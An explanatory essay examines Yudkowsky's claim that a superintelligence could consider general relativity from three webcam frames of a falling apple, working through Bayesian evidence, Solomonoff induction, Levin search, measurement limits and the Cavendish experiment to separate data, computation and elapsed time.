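# Could a superintelligence quickly rederive general relativity from everyday observations, and how should tests separate speed from intelligence?

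## The claim about the falling apple, and the ideas needed to judge it

In general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915, matter and energy curve space and time, and people experience this curvature as gravity. The theory replaced Isaac Newton's theory of 1687, in which masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of video. A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task.

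Readers have argued since then about how much any mind could work out from so little. The claim also raises a problem of measurement, because a machine may find a law of nature fast either by trying candidates quickly or by choosing good candidates to try. Timing the answer is not enough to distinguish the two.

### The story of the grids

Yudkowsky made the claim in *That Alien Message*, a piece published online on 22 May 2008 that is mostly a short story. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 on today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change, one every second or so, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. The timing looks regular only from Earth. People read the changes as binary digits. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when there have been 4,194,304 digits.

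Analysts soon notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only a few places and that the sequence roughly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups. The message therefore makes sense as a grid, 512 cells wide and 256 deep, in which each cell resembles its neighbours as points in a picture do. The resemblance is stronger along the rows than down the columns, unlike in an ordinary flat picture. Years later, two explanations survive. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a lattice of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. As a guard against theories that merely fit old data, bright students who have never studied the message see only its first 32 rows and try to predict the remaining 224.

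A second grid arrives ten years after the first. To within 128 bits, it matches small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space, and it looks nothing like the next step of any of the favoured automata. Physicists start writing equations of motion. The third grid, ten years later, shows how the movements change and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and from the fifth onwards the grids look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

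Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory might rank below Newtonian mechanics, but it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". The superintelligence might need only one frame if it showed a bent blade of grass. His reasons are that the laws of physics are not very complicated in an absolute sense, and that Bernhard Riemann had invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it.

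It takes three frames to show that the apple accelerates, because two give only one displacement and the third shows that the displacement is changing. The third grid in the story serves the same purpose.

The story is weak evidence, because its author chose both what the grids contained and how well the physicists would do. A day later, in *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky explained why he had written about a civilisation of Einsteins instead of a machine in a box. He thought readers would assume that a machine could not interpret a picture because nobody had told it how, whereas with the Einsteins they would apply their own ingenuity to the grid of bits. Several readers immediately objected that these humans bring a whole world's science to the problem, while the machine has only its frames. The story already contains a partial reply, which is that mathematicians would have invented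 calculus without ever seeing an accelerating billiard ball, and vector spaces without ever seeing a solid object projected onto a plane. That is plausible for the mathematics but less so for the physics, because the people in the story already know a world in which objects persist, move smoothly and obey short equations, and they look for the same things in the grids.

### Newton's and Einstein's accounts of a fall

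Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant of nature. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. By Newton's second law, acceleration equals force divided by mass. For an apple of mass m above an Earth of mass M, the force is GMm/r², so the apple's mass cancels and its acceleration is GM/r². At the Earth's surface this acceleration is about 9.8 metres per second per second for every body, as long as air does not interfere, and the distance an apple falls from rest grows with the square of the time.

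The cancellation is odd because mass enters that calculation in two ways. It sets how hard gravity pulls on the apple (gravitational mass) and how strongly the apple resists a change in its motion (inertial mass). Nothing in Newton's theory requires these to be equal. In electricity, the strength of the pull depends on charge, which can be the same for particles with different inertial masses. Yudkowsky points out in *Einstein's Speed*, an essay from the day before the story, that an electron and a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, can have the same charge and different masses.

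Einstein treated the equality as a clue. If all bodies fall alike, somebody in a closed room cannot find out by dropping things whether the room is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space at 9.8 metres per second per second. The equivalence principle generalises this by stating that no local experiment can distinguish the effects of gravity from those of acceleration. The experiment must be local because the difference can be detected over larger distances. If a room many kilometres wide stood on the Earth, two apples released at opposite ends would drift slightly towards each other, since each falls towards the Earth's centre, but they would not do so in an accelerating room.

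General relativity explains why the two masses are equal. In this theory, space and time form a four-dimensional whole called spacetime, and a body in free fall follows the straightest line that curved spacetime allows. That line does not depend on the body's mass. A falling apple follows such a line with no force acting on it, while an apple on a branch is kept off that line by the pull of its stem.

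The field equations state how much curvature goes with how much matter:

Gμν = (8πG/c⁴) Tμν

Gμν, which is not the constant G, describes the curvature at a point. Tμν describes the density and flow of energy and momentum there, and c is the speed of light. The indices μ and ν each run over the four dimensions, so the one line stands for ten equations. The factor 8πG/c⁴ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ in standard units, so it takes an enormous amount of matter to bend spacetime noticeably. Where gravity is weak and speeds are low, as with a falling apple, the equations reproduce Newton's law almost exactly.

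### Bayes' rule, with an apple

A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. For two rival hypotheses the rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. In Mark Xu's example, the odds that a stranger is named "Mark Xu" are, generously, 1 to 1,000,000. Once he introduces himself by that name, most people would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows it. The introduction must therefore have had a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000 to 1, or about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

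Suppose a camera recording 30 frames a second films an apple that starts to fall at the first frame. The apple drops about 5 millimetres by the second frame and another 16 by the third. A reasoner compares two hypotheses, that things fall at constant speed and that they fall with constant acceleration, and starts at 10 to 1 in favour of constant speed. At constant speed, the apple would fall only another 5 millimetres between the second and third frames. If, allowing for blur, a reading of 16 millimetres is 1,000 times more probable under acceleration, the third frame alone shifts the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of acceleration.

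We can apply the same rule to Newtonian gravity and general relativity, starting with odds of, say, 1,000 to 1 in Newton's favour. The two theories predict positions for the apple that differ by far less than the width of a pixel, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1, and the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 after three frames or three thousand. The reasoner's preference between the theories therefore depends on the starting odds until it observes something for which their predictions measurably differ.

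Yudkowsky accepts that data have limits of this kind. In the story's commentary he names three: a reasoner cannot expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything with which it has zero correlation. But he argues that people greatly underestimate how much can be learned within these limits. Narrowing a billion equally likely hypotheses to one takes at least 30 bits if each bit eliminates half of what remains, and 72 if each eliminates only a quarter. He holds that even his civilisation of Einsteins stays far below the performance of Solomonoff induction, an ideal, uncomputable method that weighs every computable hypothesis by the length of its shortest program.

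### What "considering general relativity" could mean

On the weakest reading, the superintelligence only invents the equations. It might do that without the webcam, just as mathematicians study geometries without needing them to describe anything. This reading is easy to grant, but it makes the apple irrelevant. In a long attack on the passage published in April 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal sets this reading aside for a similar reason. A monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations, but nobody would say it had deduced them.

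A live hypothesis is a theory that the reasoner has picked out as a candidate for the world it is looking at and would make an effort to test. Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence might reach one in *Changing the Definition of Science*, shortly before the story. His superintelligence sees an apple fall for the first time, notices that the distance it falls grows as the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises Newton's laws. It then notices that Newtonian gravity acts across empty space, and it looks for an explanation in which influences pass from each place to the next. This leads it to laws that keep the same form for all observers and contain a maximum speed, and then to the thought that general relativity "might be worth testing".

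The claim that titotal attacks is stronger and has two parts. After seeing only three frames of a falling apple, the superintelligence would give a high probability to Newtonian mechanics, including the law of gravity. After one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass, it would give "a decently high likelihood" to general relativity. He concedes that other interpretations exist, but says commenters seem to have taken the passage his way. At least one early reader concluded that general relativity should be the most probable theory after such images. But in his sentence Yudkowsky expressly allows Newtonian mechanics to rank higher, and he gives no figure for general relativity. Most of titotal's case concerns what a camera can physically register, and that evidence also matters on the weaker reading.

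Yudkowsky does not claim that a superintelligence could go further and confirm general relativity from the apple. In *Einstein's Speed* he separates the private judgement a scientist uses to decide what to test from the experiments science demands before it accepts the result. Watching an apple could not serve as such an experiment, because what it shows is equally likely under the competing theories (a likelihood ratio of 1).

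The wording favours the live-hypothesis reading, but the claim is still demanding on that reading. Yudkowsky himself argued in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) that a reasoner needs evidence just to find a hypothesis, before any question of believing it. Singling out the right candidate among 100 million takes about 27 bits, even if the thinker calls the result a hunch. Commenters replied that a lucky guess can also land on the right equations. That is true of one physicist among many, but it doesn't help predict what a given mind will do. A machine needs less evidence if it keeps many theories in play. Narrowing the 100 million candidates to a list of a thousand that includes the right one takes about 17 bits.

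Those bits need a source. In the route that Yudkowsky sketches, the apple's fall shows that distance grows with the square of the time. Nearly everything after that comes from preferring laws that avoid action at a distance and take the same form for all observers. The hard part of the claim is whether a mind that has seen three video frames could have good reason for that preference.

### Three budgets

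"Quickly" can refer to three quantities. The observation budget is how much data a reasoner gets. The computation budget is how many elementary operations it performs, where an elementary operation is the smallest step counted in a test. Elapsed time is how long the reasoner takes to answer, measured by an outside clock.

| | The story's humans, up to the third grid | The superintelligence with the webcam |
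|---|---|---|
| Observation budget | three grids, 12,582,912 bits | three frames of video |
| Computation budget | a civilisation's best minds, for two decades | not stated |
| Elapsed time | about twenty years | not stated |

The two cases involve fairly similar amounts of data but very different amounts of time. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits, somewhat more than a grid. At 30 frames a second, the third frame arrives a fifteenth of a second after the first. But when Yudkowsky says that "we" would think of general relativity too, he gives our civilisation ten years for each frame.

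He moves between the budgets elsewhere. In *My Childhood Role Model* he calls Einstein wasteful with his sensory data and, separately, with the firing of his neurons, which is a matter of computation. The same essay also considers time, calculating that a month of sixteen-hour days has room for 5,760 important insights if each takes five minutes. Readers have switched between budgets too. In a 2009 discussion, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter describes the feat as coming up with general relativity, and noticing that it fits the apple's motion, "in less than a second".

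Reducing the time a computation takes does not necessarily reduce the data or the number of operations it uses. Running the same program on a computer a thousand times faster shortens the elapsed time but leaves the other two unchanged. A machine that checks a billion candidate laws and a machine that tries the right law among its first ten may both answer within a second, and only a count of operations would show the difference.

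The 2008 passage fixes the observation budget but leaves the other budgets open, which fits its moral about using data efficiently. A superintelligence would still support its claim if it needed a century of computing to get from the third frame to general relativity, but not if it produced the theory in a second after reading a library of physics.

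## How much data and how much computing the formal theory asks for

Yudkowsky measured his imaginary physicists against Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the early 1960s. The method favours short programs, so a reasoner has grounds for preferring one law to another before seeing any evidence. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine infinite computing power to illustrate the limit the method sets. Real machines have finite computing power, so the amounts of data and computing required need separate calculations.

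### Description length and Solomonoff induction

The description length of some data is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces them. A one-line program can print a million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1, so their description length is small, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. The description length of a theory is the length of the shortest program that specifies it precisely enough to calculate its predictions.

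The figure depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program written for one language will run in another if a translator is included, and the translator's length doesn't grow with the data. The difference hardly matters when there is a great deal of data, but it can matter a lot when comparing two theories of gravity, since one language might have the geometry of curved spaces built in and another might not.

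Solomonoff induction treats every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program of L bits starts with the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and predicts the next digit by adding up the weights of the programs that remain. If x is the data so far, and M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, then

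probability that the next digit is 1 = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs are consistent with them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever, and the other is 15 bits long and prints 0101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the next digit is 0 with probability 32/33.

General relativity is among the hypotheses the method covers. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who built a theory of ideal agents on Solomonoff's work, says in the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are both, in a sense, computable.

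The method has a guarantee that helps Yudkowsky's case. If some program of L bits produces the data exactly, then M(x) never falls below 2⁻ᴸ, however long the data become. M(x) at least halves each time the method gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most L times. For a world that an 8,000-bit program could produce, the limit is 8,000 times, and a single webcam frame has millions of bits.

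But the guarantee covers only predictions, so it doesn't help find the true theory if a false one predicts the same digits. No machine can carry out the method exactly, either, because no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything.

### What extra frames can settle

If the shortest program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than the shortest for Newtonian gravity, Solomonoff induction starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1, in favour of Newtonian gravity. Video frames for which both programs predict the same pixels don't change these odds, so they would be the same after a year of such video.

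If the predictions differ at all, the odds will eventually move, but noise can make this very slow. When two theories' predictions for a reading differ by a fraction f of the typical random error, that reading adds on average f²/(2 ln 2) bits of evidence for the true theory. If the difference is one millionth of the error, collecting 100 bits takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ independent readings, or roughly 150,000 years of video at 30 frames a second and one reading per frame.

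The number of bits in a video is therefore a poor guide to what it can reveal about gravity. One commenter under titotal's *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) guessed that a program for general relativity would take "less than a KB", and called a couple of megabytes of images overkill by comparison. The guarantee gives this some support for prediction. But nearly all of those megabytes describe the apple's colouring, the background and the sensor's noise, which are equally probable under Newtonian gravity and general relativity. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on. He also asks what the 21st frame of a fall could add once the first 20 have established that the acceleration is constant.

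Titotal lists other explanations that fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or attract objects through some unseen property like electric charge. Perhaps objects accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations, counts heavily against it.

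This last step is weaker than it looks if simplicity means description length, because a huge number can have a very short description. A program can write 10²⁵ by giving the exponent, which takes a handful of bits, so the planet's size adds little to the description. Newton's theory is at a disadvantage instead because a program that only has to move the apple needs neither a planet nor a law about masses.

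A separate online exchange shows where preferring simpler theories does help. One participant claimed that a few minutes of almost any video would be enough to derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity too, because very few programs as short as those theories could fit the footage. His opponent objected that a neural network with the right coefficients can fit almost anything. The first participant replied that such a network has at least a megabyte of parameters, while general relativity takes a few thousand bits. Preferring simpler theories does rule out the network, since the prior odds against it are enormous, but it doesn't help rule out Newtonian gravity or a constant downward acceleration, which are also short.

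In one sense, Solomonoff induction makes Yudkowsky's claim true at once. It gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame, so a reasoner that really used the method would already be considering general relativity, along with every other computable theory, without any evidence from the apple. Having a theory under consideration means much only for a machine with limited computing power, because such a machine has to leave most theories out.

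### Levin search and the 85-bit limit

Leonid Levin, a mathematician then working in the Soviet Union, found a way to include computing time in the early 1970s. His measure Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt = the smallest value of L + log₂ t, over all programs that produce the data

L is the program's length in bits and t is the number of elementary operations it performs. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁵⁰ operations scores 150. A 130-bit program that prints the same output in 2¹⁰ operations scores 140, which is better even though the program is longer.

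Levin also gave a procedure that tries programs in roughly this order. It needs a way to check whether an answer is correct, such as comparing it with the recorded frames.

1. Set a counter k to 1.
2. Run every program of at most k bits, allowing a program of L bits 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ operations.
3. Test the outputs, and stop if one passes.
4. Otherwise add 1 to k and return to step 2.

Each time k rises by one, the search doubles the time for each program it is already running and adds programs one bit longer. A 20-bit program that needs 2¹⁰ operations, about a thousand, to produce and check its answer has enough time once k reaches 30. If no program is the beginning of another, each round takes at most 2ᵏ operations, so the whole search through that round takes at most about two billion. In general, the search reaches an L-bit program that needs t operations within about 4 × 2ᴸ × t operations, a small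 multiple of 2 to the power of the program's Kt score.

Levin's search is as fast as the fastest program for the problem, apart from a constant factor of about 2ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, the factor is about 10³⁰.

A machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of the first exascale supercomputers, performs 3.2 × 10²⁵, or about 2⁸⁵, in a year. Even if it could generate and check each candidate in a single operation, a year of blind search would get through only the candidates up to about 85 bits long. If each candidate took a million operations, the limit would be about 65 bits. Doubling the machine's speed adds one bit to the limit, and making it a billion times faster adds 30.

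| Length of the candidates | Number of candidates | Time at 10¹⁸ candidates a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1 second |
| 85 bits | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | about 1.2 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 8,192 bits (one kilobyte) | about 10²⁴⁶⁶ | more than 10²⁴⁴⁰ years |

The last row corresponds to the commenter's guess of less than a kilobyte. The participant who thought a few minutes of video would be enough estimated that general relativity would take a program of under 500 lines and a length of under 10,000 bits. These two figures agree only if the program is much shorter than 500 lines, because 500 lines of thirty characters come to 120,000 bits before compression. These are all off-the-cuff estimates, but blind search would still be hopeless if they were ten times too high. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have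 performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, enough to try every candidate about 400 bits long.

So a machine can't arrive at general relativity by trying programs in order of length. It needs hypothesis selection, a way to pick out promising candidates so that it has few to check.

One way is to build up a vocabulary. Suppose a machine has a library of 1,000 mathematical ideas, including "metric", "curvature" and "conserved quantity". Naming one idea takes about 10 bits, so a theory that combines eight of them takes about 80 bits, just within the year's limit. Yudkowsky's remark that Riemann's geometry already existed when Einstein needed it describes this kind of saving.

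Building the library takes computation, however. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay prompted by the same passage about the apple, argues that inferences have to be built one after another, and that the only way to skip steps is to reuse knowledge from somewhere else. A superintelligence could in principle produce its own mathematics without a webcam, but this would take a great deal more computation, even though it would require no more observations. It would also have to choose which thousand ideas to keep. Human mathematicians made that choice over centuries, while many of them were also working on physics.

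The other way is to work in stages. If an 8,000-bit theory splits into 100 pieces of 80 bits, and the machine can tell when it has each piece right, the search takes 100 × 2⁸⁰ operations instead of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. At one candidate per operation, that is a little under four years on the same machine. But something must confirm each piece before the machine goes on to the next, so the computing needed depends on the data. Varied observations can confirm intermediate steps and save a huge amount of computing. Three frames of an apple can confirm that it accelerates, but not the steps from Newton's theory to Einstein's.

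### The dispute over which theory is simpler

The 100-bit gap between the theories was only an assumption, and readers of titotal's post disagreed about which theory is shorter. One commenter objected that titotal had made Newtonian gravity the default without giving a reason, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find general relativity just as simple, or simpler. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. He asked which theory a programmer would choose to simulate an apple falling in a room. He would use neither himself, just F = mg, a constant force proportional to mass, because nobody could see the difference.

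The commenter thought this confused two kinds of prior. A simplicity prior, such as Solomonoff's, penalises only a program's length. A speed prior also penalises the time it takes to run. Programmers store positions as rounded numbers because computers require it, without concluding that space itself is grainy. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, is elegant as an equation even though physicists still cannot solve it in many cases. As for symbols, the commenter wrote out Einstein's equation with the cosmological constant Λ, a term that lets empty space have curvature of its own:

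Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν

Here gμν is the metric, which gives distances and times in spacetime, while Rμν and R are measures of curvature calculated from it. The constant κ is 8πG/c⁴. The equation has few symbols, though titotal replied that it gets ugly when you expand its terms. The commenter suspected that Newton's law looks short partly because people take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols needed to specify it.

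Both sides are partly right about what Solomonoff induction would count. It weighs programs that print the observations, so a differential equation has to come with a method of solving it, and titotal's count of lines of code is the better measure. But Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize running time, so the method can be very crude, such as dividing spacetime into tiny cells and computing them one by one. The program for general relativity still has to calculate curvature from the metric, which the Newtonian program doesn't, so Newton's theory would almost certainly give a shorter program for observations of an apple, and F = mg a shorter one still. Switching to Kt, which does count running time, makes less difference than one might expect from the argument over priors. If the relativistic program takes a billion times as many operations as the Newtonian one, its disadvantage grows by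 about 30 bits.

General relativity can make up the difference only if the hypothesis has to explain more than a falling object. titotal conceded that it could count as the simpler theory to someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. His three-frame machine has none of this information. The commenter agreed that general relativity is much more natural after special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time without gravity, and said they were deliberately not defending the claim about three frames.

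Another commenter wanted the hypothesis to explain why apples exist. The commenter argued that a purely Newtonian world could not support organic chemistry, so a machine that simulated many possible worlds would come to favour quantum mechanics and general relativity together. This is a good argument for quantum mechanics, which explains why atoms are stable, but it is much less clear that apples need general relativity.

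### Lovelock's theorem and the spin-2 route

Physicists know two arguments that lead to Einstein's equation from a short list of premises. A machine that had these premises would hardly need to search for the equation.

David Lovelock, a mathematician, proved the theorem behind one of them in 1971. It assumes that spacetime has four dimensions and that the metric alone describes gravity. The side of the equation that describes gravity must take the same form in all coordinates and contain no derivatives of the metric higher than the second. It must also satisfy a conservation law automatically, to match the conservation of energy and momentum on the side that describes matter. Lovelock showed that only one family of expressions meets all these conditions:

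aGμν + bgμν

Gμν is the curvature term in Einstein's equation, and a and b are constants. Setting the expression equal to the energy and momentum of matter gives general relativity, leaving only the strength of gravity and the cosmological constant to measure. Once a reasoner has the premises, it needs almost no more bits to specify the theory.

The premises also need justification. Other theories become possible with more than four dimensions, higher derivatives, or an extra field alongside the metric, and physicists have studied many of them. An apple's fall might suggest the equivalence principle and so make curved spacetime attractive, but curved spacetime does not lead uniquely to general relativity. In 1923 the French mathematician Élie Cartan rewrote Newtonian gravity as a theory of curved spacetime in which freely falling bodies follow the straightest available lines. His version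 has no maximum speed. A machine would need evidence for a maximum speed, or a strong prior preference for one, before Lovelock's conditions applied.

The other argument, which the commenter who defended the simplicity of general relativity also mentioned, starts from quantum field theory. This theory combines quantum mechanics with special relativity and describes forces as carried by particles. Each kind of particle has a mass and a spin, a fixed amount of built-in rotation. Gravity reaches across astronomical distances, which suggests that its particle has no mass. A spin-1 particle, such as the photon, makes like charges repel, but masses attract each other, so gravity's particle can't have spin 1. A spin-2 particle produces universal attraction, and it must respond to every kind of energy, including the energy of gravity itself. Accounting for gravity's own energy adds a correction,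 which also carries energy and so requires another correction, and so on. Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg, Stanley Deser and others showed between the 1950s and 1970 that the consistent result, at low energies, is Einstein's theory.

A machine that already had quantum field theory could therefore reach general relativity in a few steps. It would still have to rule out a spin-0 particle, which also produces attraction. The usual way is to observe that gravity bends light, since the simplest spin-0 theory predicts no bending. But discovering quantum field theory is a much larger task than discovering general relativity.

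A sceptical commenter doubted that a machine with limited computing power could get that far, since a classical computer can't simulate a quantum system of any size in a reasonable time. The obvious method of simulating n interacting two-state particles keeps track of 2ⁿ numbers, which adds about n to the Kt score. An apple contains around 10²⁵ atoms, so an exact simulation would add at least that many bits, compared with perhaps 30 for a slow program in general relativity. The reply was that, instead of simulating the apple, the machine could make rough working models of what it sees, notice symmetries in them and look for simple theories with the same symmetries. Physicists work in much the same way, but they build their rough models from far more than three frames.

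### Bridge rules

Einstein's equation doesn't specify a camera's location or its pixel values. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) is about the inference problems of an agent that is part of the physical world. It uses the term "bridge rules" for the part of a hypothesis that locates the agent in the universe and translates the basic quantities of physics into observations, such as a camera's pixel values. The laws of physics can't supply this translation by themselves because they don't single out any observer.

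A commenter under titotal's post used bridge rules to challenge the idea that a kilobyte of physics is easy to find. The commenter was discussing AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions and by construction gets the top score on one formal measure of intelligence. To arrive at Newtonian gravity, AIXI would also have to infer that a camera is taking a picture on an Earth-sized planet where apples exist, which takes far more bits than the law itself. Because AIXI penalizes every bit equally, the commenter expected it to prefer more complicated laws with simpler bridge rules.

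One such hypothesis might be that the world is a flat grid of coloured cells, in which a red patch slides downwards faster and faster. Its bridge rule is trivial, because each cell is a pixel. titotal gave a similar real example. He revealed at the end of his post that his pictures of an apple and of grass were both computer graphics, and that the code that made them contained neither theory of gravity. A graphics program is much longer than the laws of physics, as one reader objected, but the fair comparison is with the laws plus everything needed to get from them to this apple in front of this camera.

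The reply to the objection was that the bridge rules may not be so long. The commenter who had suggested a kilobyte for the laws thought that general relativity, quantum field theory and a megabyte of bridge rules might be enough, along with some data about local conditions, and that a gigabyte of video was a plausible amount to learn them from. Three uncompressed frames come to about 2.8 megabytes, so on paper they have room for the laws and a megabyte of bridge rules.

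The bridge rules add a fixed number of bits to the longer hypothesis, while its better predictions save some in every frame, so it wins once the total saving exceeds the added length. If a megabyte of bridge rules, about 8 million bits, saves 10,000 bits a frame compared with the flat grid, the saving equals the added length after 800 frames, or 27 seconds of video. For that to happen by the third frame, the rules would have to save nearly 3 million bits a frame, more than a third of the uncompressed image. The saving also shrinks if the frames are all alike, so 27 seconds of video from a camera moving around an orchard would support the hypothesis of a solid, three-dimensional world much more than 27 seconds of a motionless wall.

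This objection affects whether a reasoner would consider either theory of gravity, but it matters much less to the choice between them. Newton's theory and Einstein's need nearly the same description of the camera, planet and apple, so most of the length of the bridge rules cancels when a reasoner compares the two. A machine that already had those rules would still face the original gap in length between the theories, and the frames would not help it close that gap.

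Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, starts without assuming an external world or physical laws. It postulates only that universal induction, the kind of prediction Solomonoff described, determines the chances of what an observer sees next, given the observer's own state. A program predicting webcam frames could similarly forecast the fourth frame very well without ever representing a planet, a mass or a curved spacetime.

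## What a webcam and other everyday observations show about gravity

### What three frames measure

A forecast of the fourth frame can only be as good as the measurement of the fall in the first three. Call the distances the apple has fallen in those frames x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its acceleration is then

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

where Δt is the time between frames, here a thirtieth of a second. The top line, called the second difference, comes to about 11 mm for an apple falling at 9.8 metres per second per second, whatever its starting speed. If 480 rows of pixels cover a metre, each pixel is about 2 mm high, so an error of 1 mm in each position is realistic. The three errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 mm, which fixes the acceleration to about 22%.

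This assumes that the machine knows the scale. A camera records pixels, so without the apple's size or distance the machine only has an acceleration in pixels per frame squared. It also can't check that the acceleration is constant until the fourth frame, because three positions always fit some constant acceleration exactly. Precision then improves quickly with more frames. Sixteen frames, which cover half a second and a fall of 1.2 metres, determine the acceleration to about 0.25%.

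A theory of gravity needs much finer detail. In Newton's theory, the Earth's pull weakens by about 3 parts in 10⁷ for each metre of height. The correction from general relativity is on the order of GM/rc², or a little under 10⁻⁹.

| Effect on a falling apple | Size compared with its acceleration |
|---|---|
| Measurement error over three frames | 0.22 |
| Upward push of the displaced air | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
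| Air resistance at the third frame, starting from rest | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weakening of gravity over one metre of height | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Relativistic correction | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pull of a second apple half a metre away | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |

To detect gravity weakening with height by filming half-second drops from two heights a metre apart, someone would need about 120 million drops at each height just to make the random error as small as the effect. That is nearly four years of continuous dropping, assuming the air and the camera introduce no steady errors.

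The relativistic correction changes the 11 mm by about 8 × 10⁻¹² metres, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. Three frames provide about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits of evidence for the correction, by the formula for noisy readings given earlier. Even a perfect camera would hardly help, because over such a short drop the correction multiplies the acceleration by an almost constant factor, and a very slightly heavier Earth would have the same effect in Newton's theory.

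### Two apples and a torsion balance

Two apples falling side by side accelerate downwards together and don't visibly approach each other. titotal argues that, for a machine that doesn't know about the Earth, this is evidence against Newton's law, which says that masses attract.

His figures for the attraction need correcting. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, close to his 2 × 10⁻¹². But he gives the same number for the acceleration, apparently forgetting to divide by the apple's mass. The acceleration is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second per second. With no other forces acting, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not 0.1 as he says, and they would collide after about 1.2 days, not five.

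His conclusion still holds, because during the three frames each apple moves about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres towards the other, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational pull between the apples. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help, because two apples side by side alter the flow of air between them, which could draw them together every time.

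The absence of visible attraction is only weak evidence against Newton's law, though, because the law doesn't specify the value of the constant G, which has to be measured. If two apples approach each other by less than a millimetre in half a second, we can conclude only that G is less than about 150 million times its real value.

titotal's broader argument is that scientists have to isolate one variable at a time, and his example is the experiment that the English scientist Henry Cavendish described in *Experiments to determine the Density of the Earth* in 1798. Cavendish hung a six-foot wooden arm from a thin wire, with a lead ball about two inches across at each end. This is a torsion balance, in which a tiny sideways force is enough to twist the wire. He placed two lead weights of about 158 kg near the balls, on opposite sides, so that both pulls turned the arm the same way. Then he moved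 the weights to the other sides and the arm turned back. The stiffness of the wire, which he worked out from the time the arm took to swing, gave him the force.

The force on each ball was about one fifty-millionth of its weight. The end of the arm moved 18 to 20 mm, more than a degree, in the first experiments, and about 4 mm after Cavendish fitted a stiffer wire. titotal writes that the arm turned by a 50-millionth of a degree, which seems to confuse the force with the angle.

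A webcam could have filmed that. The hard part was making sure nothing else was moving the arm. If one side of the case was slightly warmer than the other, the air inside circulated and pushed the arm, so Cavendish shut the apparatus in a room, watched it through a telescope from outside and moved the weights with a pulley. He also kept the room dark to avoid temperature differences, according to *June 1798* (2008), a short history from the American Physical Society. To see what the weights' iron rods did alone, he took the weights off. The arm moved more than the rods' gravity could explain, so he suspected magnetism and switched to copper rods. He found that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water, within 1% of the modern value.

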